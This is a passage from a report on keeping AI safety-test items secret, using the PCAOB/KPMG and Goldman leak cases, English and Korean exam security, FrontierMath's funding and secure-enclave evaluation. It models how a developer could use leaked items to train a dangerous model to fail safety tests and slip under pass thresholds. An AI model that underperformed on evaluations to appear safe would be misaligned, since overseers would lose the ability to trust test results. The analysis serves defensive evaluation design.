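In April 2022, the PCAOB imposed the last sanction, fining Scott Marcello, KPMG's former vice chair of audit, $100,000 and censuring him. According to the PCAOB (2022), a subordinate told Marcello in early 2016 that staff under him had obtained highly confidential PCAOB information, and he failed to take appropriate action. He neither admitted nor denied this. The PCAOB had never punished anyone for failing to supervise, and the fine was its largest on an individual in a settled case. If Marcello had acted when he was told, the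 scheme might have ended about a year earlier.

### What the PCAOB's controls did and didn't stop

The PCAOB already had several controls in place, most of which a test body would recognise.

| Control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ethics rules against disclosure, which continued to apply after staff left and which every employee certified | Sweet, Holder and Wada disclosed anyway |
| A warning of civil and criminal penalties on entering the database | Wada allegedly went in and took the list |
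| Recusal from work on a future employer | Holder recused herself and then passed on another secret |
| Telling the firm about inspections in stages | Sweet gave KPMG the whole list while more than half of it was still secret |

All of these except the staged announcements depended on the employee choosing to comply. Recusal also takes a person off a piece of work without preventing them from hearing about it or looking it up. The PCAOB evidently had no effective barrier to copying files onto a personal drive, and, judging by the 2018 charges, Wada could still open KPMG's files after he had moved to inspecting another firm. Removing his access when he changed assignment would have taken little effort and might have prevented the 2016 and 2017 leaks.

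The SEC's orders describe no changes to the PCAOB's own security, so they don't show whether it fixed either weakness. They do record the ten replacement inspections, which corrected the 2016 results. KPMG made the most useful preventive change. It now locks its electronic audit files within two business days of issuing a report, so a firm that learns the list after the files are locked has much less opportunity to use it.

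### How Goldman Sachs got the New York Fed's documents

The secrets in the Goldman case were mostly about other banks. The New York Fed supervises banks on behalf of the Federal Reserve Board, and Goldman advised some of those banks on satisfying their supervisors and winning approval for mergers. Information about what examiners were looking for would make this advice easier to sell.

Rohit Bansal was an examiner at the New York Fed from 2007 to March 2014, according to Courthouse News. He had led the examination of a Goldman client that official documents call Bank A. The client's main contact at Goldman was Joseph Jiampietro, a managing director who had earlier been a senior adviser at another banking regulator. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Order Regarding Cross Motions for Summary Disposition* (2021), an administrative judge's ruling in the case against him, Jiampietro thought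 Bansal's regulatory knowledge would help client banks with their merger applications.

The New York Fed tried to limit what Bansal could do after he left. He had been the senior supervisor of Bank A, and on leaving he signed a form that barred him from taking pay from the bank as an employee, officer, director or consultant for one year. New York State's financial regulator said the New York Fed's ethics office had told him in writing not to work for Bank A as a Goldman client until February 2015. *Goldman Sachs fined $50 million in ‘revolving-door’ case* reports that he gave Goldman this notice and that Goldman assigned him to the bank anyway.

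Jiampietro argued in his defence that Goldman's outside lawyers had read the restriction as covering only direct dealings with the client, and the Fed's lawyers did not dispute that the outside lawyers had read it this way. On Bansal's first day, 21 July 2014, Jiampietro asked him to join an internal call about Bank A.

Three days later, an analyst at the New York Fed sent Bansal a draft framework that examiners used to judge a bank's overall risk management, according to allegations published with the Federal Reserve Board's *Order to Cease and Desist* in August 2016. The Federal Reserve Board (2015) identified Bansal's source as Jason Gross, a New York Fed employee. Gross was a friend whom Bansal had once supervised, and prosecutors said he sent the information between July and September 2014, according to Newsday. Courthouse News, citing the state regulator's findings, reported that Bansal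 got about 35 confidential documents in all from his former colleague.

On 18 August Bansal emailed Jiampietro parts of the draft framework, calling them "highly confidential" and asking him not to distribute them. Jiampietro replied that he wouldn't, and he maintains that he never opened the attachments. Three days later Goldman gave another client, Bank B, a presentation containing passages copied or paraphrased from the framework and from an internal survey that examiners had completed. The Fed's lawyers said the same material appeared in at least four other client presentations, although at least one of these predated the emails.

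Bansal also obtained an examination result before the bank did. Bank A was waiting for its new supervisory rating, which could affect whether the bank got permission for a merger. On 23 September, after dinner with some former colleagues from the New York Fed, Bansal emailed Jiampietro that the bank's management score would not improve. The two spoke for ten minutes. Within a minute of hanging up, Jiampietro phoned Bank A's chief financial officer and talked for an hour, though he denies passing on the rating. The next day he shared the rating with colleagues at Goldman.

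Whether Jiampietro asked for any of this remains disputed. The Federal Reserve Board alleged in 2016 that he repeatedly told Bansal what to obtain. By 2021 its lawyers were not asking the judge to rule on that point without a hearing, because it rested on contested testimony.

The scheme ended after about two months, when Bansal emailed confidential supervisory material to a Goldman partner and several others during a conference call on 26 September. The partner recognised the material and told the compliance department. Goldman dismissed both Bansal and Jiampietro on 3 October, and the New York Fed dismissed Gross the same month.

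The penalties came in stages:

- In October 2015 Goldman agreed to pay New York State $50 million and to stay out of certain advisory work for three years. Investment Executive reports that it also had to admit that an employee had stolen confidential information and that managers had failed to supervise him effectively.
- In November 2015 Bansal and Gross each pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, the theft of government property, which carried up to a year in prison, and both accepted bans from banking.
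- In August 2016 Goldman paid the Federal Reserve Board a further $36.3 million. The Federal Reserve Board (2016) found that the firm had lacked adequate policies and training on such information since at least 2012.
- The Federal Reserve Board also sought a $337,500 fine and a lifetime ban for Jiampietro. Compliance Week reported in April 2022 that it had permanently barred him.

### Documents, memory and friends

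According to the SEC's 2018 charges, Sweet told Britt in June 2015 which banks the PCAOB planned to inspect, but he couldn't recall the last three without his notes. Britt had to email him the next day to get them. Sweet had left the PCAOB less than three months earlier and had looked at the list since. If he could forget names that soon, a tester who leaves without any files will probably forget many test items.

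A person can leak a short secret without a file, however. Bansal could pass on Bank A's rating after hearing it once at dinner. Someone could just as easily remember and repeat a test's pass threshold, or the fact that a scorer never checks whether the model waited for a reply. Longer secrets can be read aloud. Wada gave Holder 13 names in one phone call and 47 ticker symbols in another. A block on copying files would not have prevented those calls, though it would have stopped Sweet from copying files to a hard drive.

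Both leaks relied on people who stayed at the regulator after a colleague left. Holder helped Sweet, Wada helped Holder, and Gross helped Bansal, each because of a friendship that had begun at work. Holder and Wada also wanted jobs at KPMG. The exposure record shows the most that a leaver could know on the day they resign, but they can learn more if a former colleague keeps talking to them. A test body that retires every item a leaver has seen could still have the replacements leaked by a friend on the current team.

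The evidence against the two employers differs. At KPMG, senior partners asked for the list, praised its value and directed its use. The Federal Reserve Board claimed that a Goldman manager had asked for the documents, but testimony conflicted and the 2021 ruling did not establish the claim. Still, Goldman had assigned Bansal to work on the bank he used to examine, under a manager who had been told in his last review to concentrate on more lucrative work. Bansal may have felt enough pressure to act without an instruction. A developer could create similar pressure just by asking a former tester to improve its model's results on government tests.

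In both cases, a partner at the firm that benefited raised the alarm, one after growing suspicious of a warning and the other after recognising a document. The KPMG scheme lasted about 21 months, during which the PCAOB noticed the suspicious improvement but mistook it for good auditing. An AI testing body might well make the same mistake with a model that suddenly looked safer.

### How secret test items compare with an inspection list

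An inspection list and a test form are both samples, so anyone who knows the sample can fix only that part. Sweet also took the inspectors' focus areas, which resemble the scoring rules of an AI test, and the criteria for choosing audits, which are method knowledge. KPMG's consultant used those criteria to predict future inspections, much as a developer could write practice tasks in a test body's style.

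The biggest difference is how long the secret stays useful. The PCAOB draws up a new inspection list every year, so KPMG needed new leaks from people still working there, first Holder and then Wada. A test body may use the same items for several years because they are expensive to write, so a developer could benefit for years from one former employee with no remaining contacts there. If the body replaced items more often, former staff would pose less of a risk, and current staff would become the greater one, as they were at the PCAOB.

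An individual test item is also harder to pass on than a name on a list. KPMG's staff needed only a bank's name to find the right file. A simulated office network may take pages to describe, and a developer working from a vague description might train its model on the wrong thing. But KPMG then needed skilled people to spend weeks on seven banks' files, while a developer could have a model generate hundreds of practice tasks quickly.

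A partial equivalent of KPMG's faster locking of its files would be for a test body to require the developer to hand over a fixed version of the model before anyone selects the test items. If someone like Wada then passed on the current selection, the developer could no longer train the model on it. The requirement would not protect against a former staff member who already knew much of the item bank, because the developer could have trained the model on those items months earlier.

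The PCAOB could also recover from its leak more easily than an AI test body could. KPMG had plenty of other bank audits, so inspectors could inspect ten of those instead. A test body needs unused test items in reserve or has to write new ones, and the new ones may not catch a model trained using what a former employee knew about the testing methods.

The Goldman case is a better guide to leaks through an intermediary. Goldman used one regulator's documents to win business from several banks, and a consultancy that helped developers prepare for government tests could do the same with a former tester's notes. One leak would affect the results of every developer that paid for the advice, and the developers might not know where the information came from.

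Finally, the American authorities could punish everyone involved. They collected $136.3 million from the two firms and could bar accountants and bankers from their professions. Machine-learning engineers don't need a licence, and the British and American test bodies can't fine a developer for using knowledge from their former staff.

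## Limiting how much of the test any one person knows

Most of the PCAOB's controls depended on employees choosing to comply. A test body can also limit leaks through *compartmentalisation*, which means dividing knowledge of a test so that no one person knows most of it. This doesn't depend on the leaver's honesty, because nobody can pass on an item they have never seen. The tester in the earlier example, by contrast, knew 80 of the 100 items on the current form, many of the scoring rules and the pass limit.

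### A larger bank and a random draw

A test body can write many more items than a test needs and have a computer pick the items for each form at random. Suppose its bank holds 1,000 items, each form uses 100, and a departing staff member knows 150. On average, that person will know 15% of the items on a form. The model in the earlier example can complete 40% of such items, and its developer trains it to complete only 5% of the leaked ones. It would score about 35% (0.85 × 40% + 0.15 × 5%), well over the 20% limit. If we treat the items as independent, its chance of scoring low enough to pass is about one in a thousand.

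The size of the bank makes most of the difference. The tester who had seen 80 items knew 80% of a fixed 100-item form, which was enough to lower the model's score to 12%. If those 80 items were part of a bank of 1,000, the tester would know about 8% of each form, and the model would score about 37%.

The computer should draw the form only after the developer has handed over a fixed version of the model, so that no staff member can leak which form was drawn in time for the developer to use it.

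For a bank this large, staff have to write and check ten times as many items as one form needs. That is realistic for short microbiology questions but not for simulated corporate networks. A test body might only ever build a handful of those networks, so one departing employee could know them all.

Forms drawn at random also vary in difficulty, so a dangerous model could pass as safe because it got a hard form. The test body can reduce this risk by sorting items by difficulty and taking a fixed number from each group. But it has to try the items on several models to find out how difficult they are, and anyone who reads the transcripts sees the items.

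Random drawing barely protects method knowledge. The 150 items a departing staff member knows resemble the other 850, so a developer can use them as templates for practice tasks. In the puzzle experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues, 125 leaked items were enough to raise scores on the rest of the test.

### Several leavers at one developer

The protection weakens quickly when one developer hires several former staff. Suppose five of them each know an independent set of 150 items, or 15% of the bank. The chance that none of them knows a particular item is 0.85 to the fifth power, or 44%, so together they would know 56% of the bank on average.

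| Leavers at one developer | Share of the bank they know together | Score of the 40% model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 35% |
| 2 | 28% | 30% |
| 3 | 39% | 26% |
| 4 | 48% | 23% |
| 5 | 56% | 20.5% |
| 6 | 62% | 18% |

If five staff leave, the model's average score is only half a point over the limit, so ordinary variation between test forms would let it pass about half the time.

A test body that reviewed five resignations separately over three years could correctly conclude each time that the person's knowledge would barely affect a score. That conclusion would hold if the five joined different developers, but if they all joined the same one, the test would be close to useless for that developer's models.

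The test body therefore has to count exposure per developer as well as per person. It should record where each person who has left works now, and keep a running total of the test items in use that each developer's staff could know. It also has to update the record when people change jobs again, since someone who leaves for a university may join a developer two years later.

### England's exam writers

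English exam boards have a similar problem, because they hire working teachers to write exam papers. In August 2017, newspapers reported that teachers at the private schools Eton, Winchester and Charterhouse had shared confidential exam content with pupils, according to Education Hub's *Education in the media* (2017), a government news review.

The exam board found that an Eton teacher had breached the security of an economics paper. The teacher left, and the board gave the pupils assessed marks for that paper, according to Tes' *Eton teacher leaves school after leaking exam questions*. At Winchester, 13 pupils lost their results in two exams, and the school said their grades would depend on earlier exams and coursework, according to The National's *Britain's top independent schools hit by exam cheating scandal*.

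Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, then reviewed the use of teachers as exam writers. Its *Teacher involvement in developing exam papers and other confidential assessments* (2017) estimates that about 1,300 teachers a year help write the main school exams. The exam boards had proved seven cases of improper disclosure by these teachers in three years, or about one a year for every 560 writers. The true rate is probably higher, since this counts only proven cases.

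Ofqual decided against a universal ban on serving teachers writing exams. A ban would have been the surest protection, but teachers know better than anyone else how pupils will respond to a question. Ofqual also decided against a milder universal rule, which would have let teachers write exams but barred them from teaching the same course, because it would have been hard to enforce and could have stopped teachers from changing jobs. An AI test body that refused to employ anyone who might later work for a developer would lose much of its expertise, as exam writing would without serving teachers.

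Ofqual instead encouraged boards to commission more material than they need and hide from teachers which parts they will use. For the main exams at 16 and 18, Ofqual's *Conditions and guidance* says that no teacher of a subject should normally know "with certainty the content of any specific assessment". A board that does otherwise needs a compelling justification.

Leaving staff unsure which test will be used is weak protection on its own. If an exam board has two possible papers and a teacher wrote both, the teacher does not know which one pupils will get, but can prepare them for both.

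Exam boards also doubted that they could manage the new approach. In *Decisions on teacher involvement in the development of confidential assessment materials* (2018), Ofqual kept it but said that boards could prepare several whole papers if a bank of separate questions was not feasible. For an AI test body, preparing whole papers would be much worse than drawing individual items. Suppose it wrote ten forms of 100 items and picked one at random. A leaver who knew one form would have a 10% chance of knowing every item on the next test, in which case the 40% model would score about 5% and pass. If the test body instead put the same items into one bank and drew them individually, the leaver would know about 10% of any form. The model would score between 36% and 37% on average and would almost never pass.

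Ofqual's guidance on records comes close to counting how much of a test each developer has seen. Ofqual expects exam boards to track who has seen all or part of an assessment, and to keep records of conflicts of interest for as long as the material is confidential. It counts against a board if someone who helped write questions began teaching the course before pupils sat the exam and the board did not know.

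Even a good policy needs careful administration. Ofqual's *Notice of Intention* (2025) set out a £250,000 fine that the exam board Pearson had agreed to pay. Pearson's policy was to produce several possible papers whenever one of a paper's senior writers was also a teacher. In two cases in summer 2023 it produced no alternatives. In four other qualifications it did, but staff errors meant the writers could have worked out which version pupils would get. Ofqual found no evidence of harm to pupils. Many of Pearson's staff were new, and some did not know they had to recheck for conflicts when a writer's role changed.

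Pearson also relied on examiners to declare their own conflicts of interest. It found that 195 of them had not declared schools where they had tutored under a contract with Pearson itself. The company already had records of this tutoring but had not checked them against the declarations. A test body should therefore fill in its exposure record from its own computer logs and staff lists wherever it can.

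In interviews with 12 exam writers for Ofqual's *Review of the safeguards used to prevent disclosure of confidential information* (2018), some said they forgot their questions because they had written them so long before the exam, while others said forgetting was impossible. One writer was reminded of his questions when the board sent him the mark scheme to check shortly before the exam. A test body could avoid such reminders by not showing old items to staff who are about to leave.

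Some of the writers interviewed believed that people remember topics even when they forget the questions. This matters more for an AI test body that keeps its methods secret than for an exam board, because every teacher can learn roughly how an exam works from past papers.

### Splitting items among the staff

Splitting the work between people limits what each of them knows, but a small test body can only do so much of this. If the work is evenly spread, a simple formula applies:

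average share of the bank each person knows = people who see each item / total number of testers

A test body with 20 testers might have one person write each item and two others check it. Each tester would then know 15% of the bank, or 150 items out of 1,000. With only ten testers, each would know 30%, and two who left for the same developer could together know about half the bank.

The test body could reduce the share of the test each person knows by having one colleague check each item instead of two. With 20 testers, that share would drop from 15% to 10%. But a second checker may catch an ambiguous instruction or a scorer that rejects a correct answer, and an unnoticed mistake can distort the results of every model that takes the test. Ofqual warned that stronger secrecy could lead to more mistakes in exam papers.

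The test body can also have staff check items in small, fixed groups. If three colleagues check only each other's items, all three know the same items, so a developer that hires all three learns no more items than it would from one. This is useful if colleagues tend to follow each other to new employers, as Holder followed Sweet to KPMG. However, members of a fixed group may miss the same problems, so the test body might want an outsider to check a small sample.

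Ofqual suggested a version of this for exams, in which no teacher sees all the papers that make up a qualification. If a teacher leaks one paper, the board can still grade pupils on the others. An AI test body that keeps good records of who has seen which items could build a form from items that nobody who left has seen. If five people who had each seen 150 of the 1,000 items joined the same developer, about 440 unseen items would remain, enough for four forms.

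Splitting the items among several writers does little to keep the test's method secret, because every writer needs the same instructions, and those explain how the test works. Without shared instructions, one writer might treat a request for permission as a pass while another also expected the model to wait for an answer.

### Separating writing, running, scoring and thresholds

The test body can also give different stages of the work to different people. The tester in the earlier example wrote 45 of the 100 items on the form and saw another 35 by reading transcripts. If the test body had let this person read transcripts only for the items they wrote, the leaked share would have been 45% instead of 80%. The model would then have scored about 24% instead of 12%, and the test body would probably have stopped it.

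Staff need different information at each stage of a test. The person who runs the test can usually start it and check that it has finished without opening the items. The people who set the pass limit need to know what kinds of tasks the test contains and how hard they are, but don't need to read every item. Human scorers are harder to restrict because they have to read what the model did. The test body can divide transcripts among several scorers, or have software score most of them and have people check a sample.

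Drawing test items at random becomes less useful over time if the same person scores every item. A scorer who reads every transcript from one 100-item form sees 10% of a 1,000-item bank. After ten forms drawn at random, that scorer has seen about 65% of the bank (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If five scorers each read a different fifth of every form, each would see about 18% after ten forms.

Separating knowledge of the test makes it harder to work out why a model failed. If a model fails the item about deleting backups because the note about the finance manager never loaded, someone who saw only the score would count this as a real failure, while the item's author would quickly spot the problem. Letting authors read transcripts of their own items solves much of this without showing them any other part of the test. It doesn't help with faults that affect many items at once, such as a broken tool, so someone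 still has to review results across the whole test.

Limiting what each person knows protects method knowledge more than the measures described so far, because it can keep item writers from learning the pass limit and the details of the scorer. But the people who design the scorer and set the limit still know those details. A chief scientist who advises most of the teams may also learn methods from each of them without opening an item file.

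### Reading items only on controlled machines

A test body can require staff to read and write items only on computers that block copying, printing and internet access. Ofqual's *Consultation* (2018) lists secure environments for developing and storing exam questions among the safeguards used in other countries. Such computers would stop departing staff from copying files the way Sweet did, and can log who opened each item, for the exposure record.

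Controlled machines also prevent a newer kind of leak. A tester who asks a commercial chatbot to improve the wording of an item sends that item to a developer. On a controlled machine, the tester could instead use an open model that runs locally and sends nothing out.

Machines that block copying do not stop someone from remembering an item, or from photographing the screen unless staff leave their phones outside the room. Blocking copying helps most with items that are long and hard to remember. Ofqual told exam boards to consider how memorable a question would be to someone who saw it in advance, and a test body could do the same for its items. The exact contents of a simulated file server are hard to memorise, but the trick the item depends on may be short enough to state in one sentence.

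Controlled machines also slow the work down, because testers often need to install software, look things up and try an item on several models, all of which are harder without the internet. Staff can still easily take knowledge of the methods with them, since a person can explain in a short conversation how a test body scores its tasks.

### Items generated by a program

A program can generate the test items when the test begins, so that nobody can memorise the exact items beforehand. For the item about deleting backups, the program might choose one of ten things the model could destroy to save time, one of ten people with authority over it, one of ten places to hide the warning and one of ten deadlines, which gives 10,000 combinations.

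It is hard to ensure that the program generates good items. Some combinations will make no sense, such as freeing storage space by switching off a fire alarm. In others, the warning may be so easy to find that every model passes. Staff can check a few hundred practice items and then discard them, but they will miss rare faults. The scorer also has to work on items that nobody has seen, which favours simple rules that a developer might learn to exploit.

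Generating items with a program does the least to protect knowledge of the method, because the method is written down in the program. A former staff member who remembered the four lists could explain the whole family of tasks in a paragraph, and the developer could then generate as many practice items as it liked. But few people need to see the program, so it is easier to guard than a large bank of items. The test body could also have different people write several unrelated programs, so that no one who left would know how all of them worked.

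### Keeping exam writers in isolation

South Korea and China let their exam writers see the questions but prevent them from telling anyone. The teachers and professors who write South Korea's university entrance exam spend more than a month at a secret location, without phones or internet access, and cannot leave until the exam is over. When the government postponed the exam by a week after an earthquake in November 2017, they had to stay the extra week. China treats the papers for its entrance exam, the gaokao, as state secrets before the exam and isolates the writers in a similar way.

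Isolation interferes less with quality checking than compartmentalisation does, because the writers can read the whole paper, remove questions that overlap and argue about mistakes. But they give up a month of ordinary life, which few people would accept as a regular part of their job.

Isolating exam writers works because the questions only need to stay secret until students have sat the exam. A test body that reused the same questions for three years would have to isolate its writers for three years. Isolation also doesn't protect knowledge of how the exam is put together, which the writers still have when they go home, and some South Korean exam writers have sold practice questions to cram schools.

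For a single important test, a test body could get similar protection by isolating the model instead of the people. The developer would hand over a fixed version of the model before staff wrote a new form of the test. Any leak would come too late to affect that version, but it could help the developer's next model if the test body reused the items. The writers would have to work quickly, which makes mistakes more likely.

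This works only if the model does not change. Bucknall and colleagues point out that developers may have an incentive to swap versions between an external evaluation and release. If the model stays on the developer's own computers, the test body needs a way to check that it is still the same model.

### Hiding the items from the developer

Limiting what staff know achieves little if the developer can record the items when its own computers run the model. If each test uses 100 items drawn at random from a bank of 1,000, eight tests would send about 57% of the bank through those computers. That is slightly more than the five leavers in the example would know. The developer may promise not to record the items, but the test body would have to trust it.

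*Double-blind evaluation* is a design meant to close this route, and it is the one Trask and colleagues used to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in a secure enclave. It works roughly as follows:

1. The developer or the evaluator rents the encrypted computer. Whoever rents it can switch it off but gets no other special powers.
2. The computer produces a signed digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side checks the fingerprint before sending anything secret.
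3. The developer sends in the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and the evaluator sends in the test items. Both use encrypted connections.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can hide parts of its code if the hidden parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
5. When both sides have approved the code, the computer runs the test and releases the results to whoever the two sides have agreed should receive them. It then shuts down.

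An earlier trial in 2024 with the British institute and Anthropic used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of test data. The newer trial used a commercial model and unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own secret prompts. Trask and colleagues report that encryption added less than 5% to the computing required, and that the main obstacles were legal agreements and code review.

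The trial provided less protection than the design calls for. The evaluators could not inspect some of Google's code because it was proprietary, and Google's own service checked the computer's signed fingerprint. The design also assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker will not work together to read the data. In this trial, the cloud provider was Google, whose model was being tested. A government test body would get stronger protection by using a different cloud provider and checking the fingerprint independently.

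The model was also fairly small and ran on a single graphics chip. Trask and colleagues say the next step is larger models, which need many connected machines.

Even a perfect enclave would hide the items only from the developer. People who write the items can still describe them from memory in their next job. In this trial, outside suppliers wrote the prompts under strict non-disclosure terms. Staff at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit, encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and judged them. A test body could involve fewer people by running both an item generator and an automatic scorer inside the enclave, but it would then have to trust a score from items nobody had checked.

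## Contractors who work for both test bodies and developers

A developer can obtain a test item through a contractor, without hiring anyone from the test body. A *contractor* is an outside firm or person paid to write, run or score tests, or to supply training material to developers. Specialised items need expert writers, and an expert in virology or network security may have several clients. A contractor who works for both a test body and a developer can pass an item to the developer without resigning or copying a file.

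### How an item travels between clients

Suppose a virologist writes items for a test body on Mondays and training questions on Thursdays for a data firm, which sells them to a developer. One Monday she invents a laboratory experiment that fails for a subtle reason, which the model has to find. That Thursday the data firm asks for hard problems that current models get wrong, so she reuses Monday's problem with a different virus and different reagents. She may honestly believe she has written a new question. But in the puzzle experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues, training on rewritten items still raised models' scores on the originals.

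Nobody in this example means to do wrong. A former employee has to decide to reveal a secret, whereas the virologist is selling the developer the kind of question it ordered. The developer may not know that the question resembles a test item, and the data firm may not know that she works for the test body.

An accidental leak of this kind also pushes the score in a different direction from the deliberate cheating described earlier, because the developer trains its model to answer correctly. The model then passes the item about deleting backups when it shouldn't. On the virologist's item, it looks more dangerous than it is, and the test body may raise a false alarm. The developer couldn't train the model to fail without knowing which of the questions it had bought came from a test.

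A firm can leak far more than one person can. Suppose a test body buys 600 of the 1,000 items in its bank from a single firm, and all 600 reach a developer that knows what they are. The model that can really complete 40% of such tasks would score about 19% (0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 5%), which is below the 20% limit. The test body would have lost more to one supplier than to five departing testers. If no supplier provided more than 200 items, a leak from one of them could lower the score only to 33%.

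The exposure record therefore has to include contractors. Each developer's running total should count items known to its contractors as well as its employees.

### Teachers who sold questions to private academies

The best-documented case of experts selling to both sides comes from South Korea. Private academies there prepare pupils for the university entrance exam and pay well for practice questions in its style. In February 2025 the Board of Audit and Inspection reported that 249 teachers had earned about 21.3 billion won (roughly $15 million), an average of about 85 million won each, by selling questions to the academies between 2018 and June 2023.

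Some of these teachers had seen official exam papers, though many may never have, and selling practice questions isn't the same as leaking the exam. In September 2023 the education ministry compared the names of 322 teachers who had admitted to paid work for academies with its lists of official exam writers, and found 24 matches. Four had sold questions and then hidden the sales when they joined an exam-writing team, and 22 had sold questions after working on an official exam (two had done both).

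The month of isolation before the exam could not prevent these sales, because the teachers made them before they went in or after they came out. The ministry then told schools to stop giving teachers permission to write questions for academies. It also announced that it would pick exam writers at random from a pool that excluded people with commercial ties to academies.

Korea writes a new exam every year, so a teacher who had worked on one could afterwards sell mostly knowledge of its methods. A test body that reuses its items could lose the items as well. The ministry also had more power over its writers, because a government can restrict serving teachers' outside work more easily than a freelance virologist's. As at Pearson, though, declarations were not enough. The ministry found the four teachers who had hidden their sales only by comparing two lists.

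### FrontierMath and its owner

The clearest example in AI of a test supplier working for a developer is FrontierMath, a non-government set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. OpenAI had access because it had paid for the problems, not because anyone leaked them.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes Epoch's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the text of every problem and the solutions to all but 50. Epoch was holding back those 50 solutions so that it could test models independently. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and solutions with anyone else.

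Many of the mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems didn't know that OpenAI was funding the work. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the LessWrong forum that drew attention to the arrangement, they had signed NDAs and been told not to discuss the problems by email or put them into online editing tools. These precautions kept the problems from everyone except OpenAI, the developer most likely to benefit from seeing them. The public learned of OpenAI's support on 20 December 2024, the day the company announced its o3 model and the model's score of about 25% on FrontierMath.

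Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, replied under the post that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He wrote that the contract had "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch later said that it needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly, but that the agreement did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both accounts can be true if Epoch was allowed to mention a sponsor but not to name it.

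Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Commenters urged him to get the agreement in writing. One of the contributing mathematicians doubted that a written agreement would help much, since nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it had kept the promise, and people often train on data without noticing. Others pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems, by running each experimental version of a model on FrontierMath and keeping the changes that raised the score.

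There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's reported score was accurate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-back problems. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that even this check would be too weak, because OpenAI would still own the held-back problems and see their text.

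Romer's objection matters even more for a dangerous-capability test. A high score on a mathematics problem requires the right answer, or at least a way of finding it, but a developer that wants its model to fail needs only the question, because almost any wrong answer will do. Holding back the solutions would therefore not protect the test. Even if the 50 held-back problems had been completely secret, knowing the other 250, or 83% of the set, would be enough under the earlier formula for a model with a true rate of 80% to score below 20%.

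Epoch AI later changed its policy. In *What is Epoch*, it accepts that OpenAI's sole access has "diminished confidence" in FrontierMath results for OpenAI's models, and commits to owning its future benchmarks and giving AI companies equal access to them. Equal access makes comparisons between companies fairer, but for a secret government test, developers need to have equally little access. The original deal has been hard to undo, and OpenAI still had exclusive access to part of the benchmark after the June 2026 revision, which left 338 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

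### From Epoch to Mechanize

In April 2025 Besiroglu and two other Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced the company Mechanize. It builds simulated workplaces, tests and training data, and aims to automate ordinary jobs. Writing a hard test for a model takes largely the same skills as writing a hard training task, so the move made commercial sense.

Some people in AI safety were angry, and Fortune quoted the director of one campaign group calling Besiroglu a traitor. Others wondered whether the founders would draw on Epoch's benchmarks. Epoch publicly wished them luck. Jaime Sevilla, who had co-founded Epoch with Besiroglu, said he was staying and that its staff held a range of views about the risks of AI. There is no public evidence that the three took any benchmark problems with them.

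The timing matters more to a test body than the argument over motives. Barnett had left Epoch before the announcement, but according to Fortune, Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for about another month, working for an organisation that wrote tests while preparing to join one that sold training material. Epoch AI also says it has partnered with government agencies around the world, though it doesn't say that this work involved secret test items. If it ever did, the same organisation would have worked with governments on secret tests, worked with a developer, and employed the founders of a training-data company, all within about two years.

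### Scorers who share a developer's taste

A contractor can distort a test result without passing on any test items. Some data firms pay experts to write example answers that developers use to train models, and also to judge the answers that models give in tests. If the same people do both, they may prefer models that have learned to write like them.

Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, simulated this with two imaginary firms, using GPT-4o as the experts at Company Alpha and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the experts at Company Beta. They chose these models because the two had almost the same rating on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote for the better of two answers, so neither firm's "experts" should have been much more competent than the other's.

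Each firm answered the same 10,000 instructions. The researchers then trained one copy of a small Mistral model on Alpha's answers (Model A) and another on Beta's (Model B). Both models responded to 805 new queries, and both firms judged every pair of responses.

| Judge | Preferred Model A | Preferred Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Company Alpha (GPT-4o) | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Company Beta (Claude) | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

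The counts add up to 803 for each judge, two short of the number of queries, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. Bansal and Maini measure what they call self-bias as follows:

self-bias = (votes from the model's own firm − votes from the other firm) / (all votes for that model)

For Claude this gives (489 − 396) / (489 + 396), or about 10.5%. For GPT-4o it gives (407 − 314) / (407 + 314), or about 12.9%.

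The two percentages differ only because Model B got more votes in total, although Bansal and Maini suggest that the gap may reflect differences in how the two judges evaluate. Each judge cast 803 votes, so Claude's 93 extra votes for Model B and GPT-4o's 93 extra votes for Model A describe the same shift. The experiment's only result is that changing the judge moved about 12% of the votes.

It also can't show which judge was biased. GPT-4o split its votes almost evenly, hardly favouring the model trained on its own answers. If the two models were equally good, nearly all the bias was Claude's. But if Model B was much better, Claude was right and GPT-4o was biased towards Model A. A third judge with no connection to either model would have helped to settle this.

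Still, 93 votes out of 803 is too many to be due to chance, and they were enough to change the ranking. Alpha's votes put Model A ahead by 1003 to 996 on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, while Beta's put Model B ahead by 1040 to 959. For comparison, companies publicize leads of 5 to 20 points on Chatbot Arena.

The experiment measures the effect of shared taste alone, because the two firms gave their clients no test questions, templates or other inside information. This bias would add to any advantage from leaks. The experiment also used models in place of people. A single model answers in one recognisable style 10,000 times, whereas a firm with hundreds of annotators would produce a mixture of styles, which might leave less of a common taste for a model to learn. Bansal and Maini say they don't see the effect in the actual rankings published by Scale AI, which evaluates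 models from OpenAI and Cohere and has both companies as customers.

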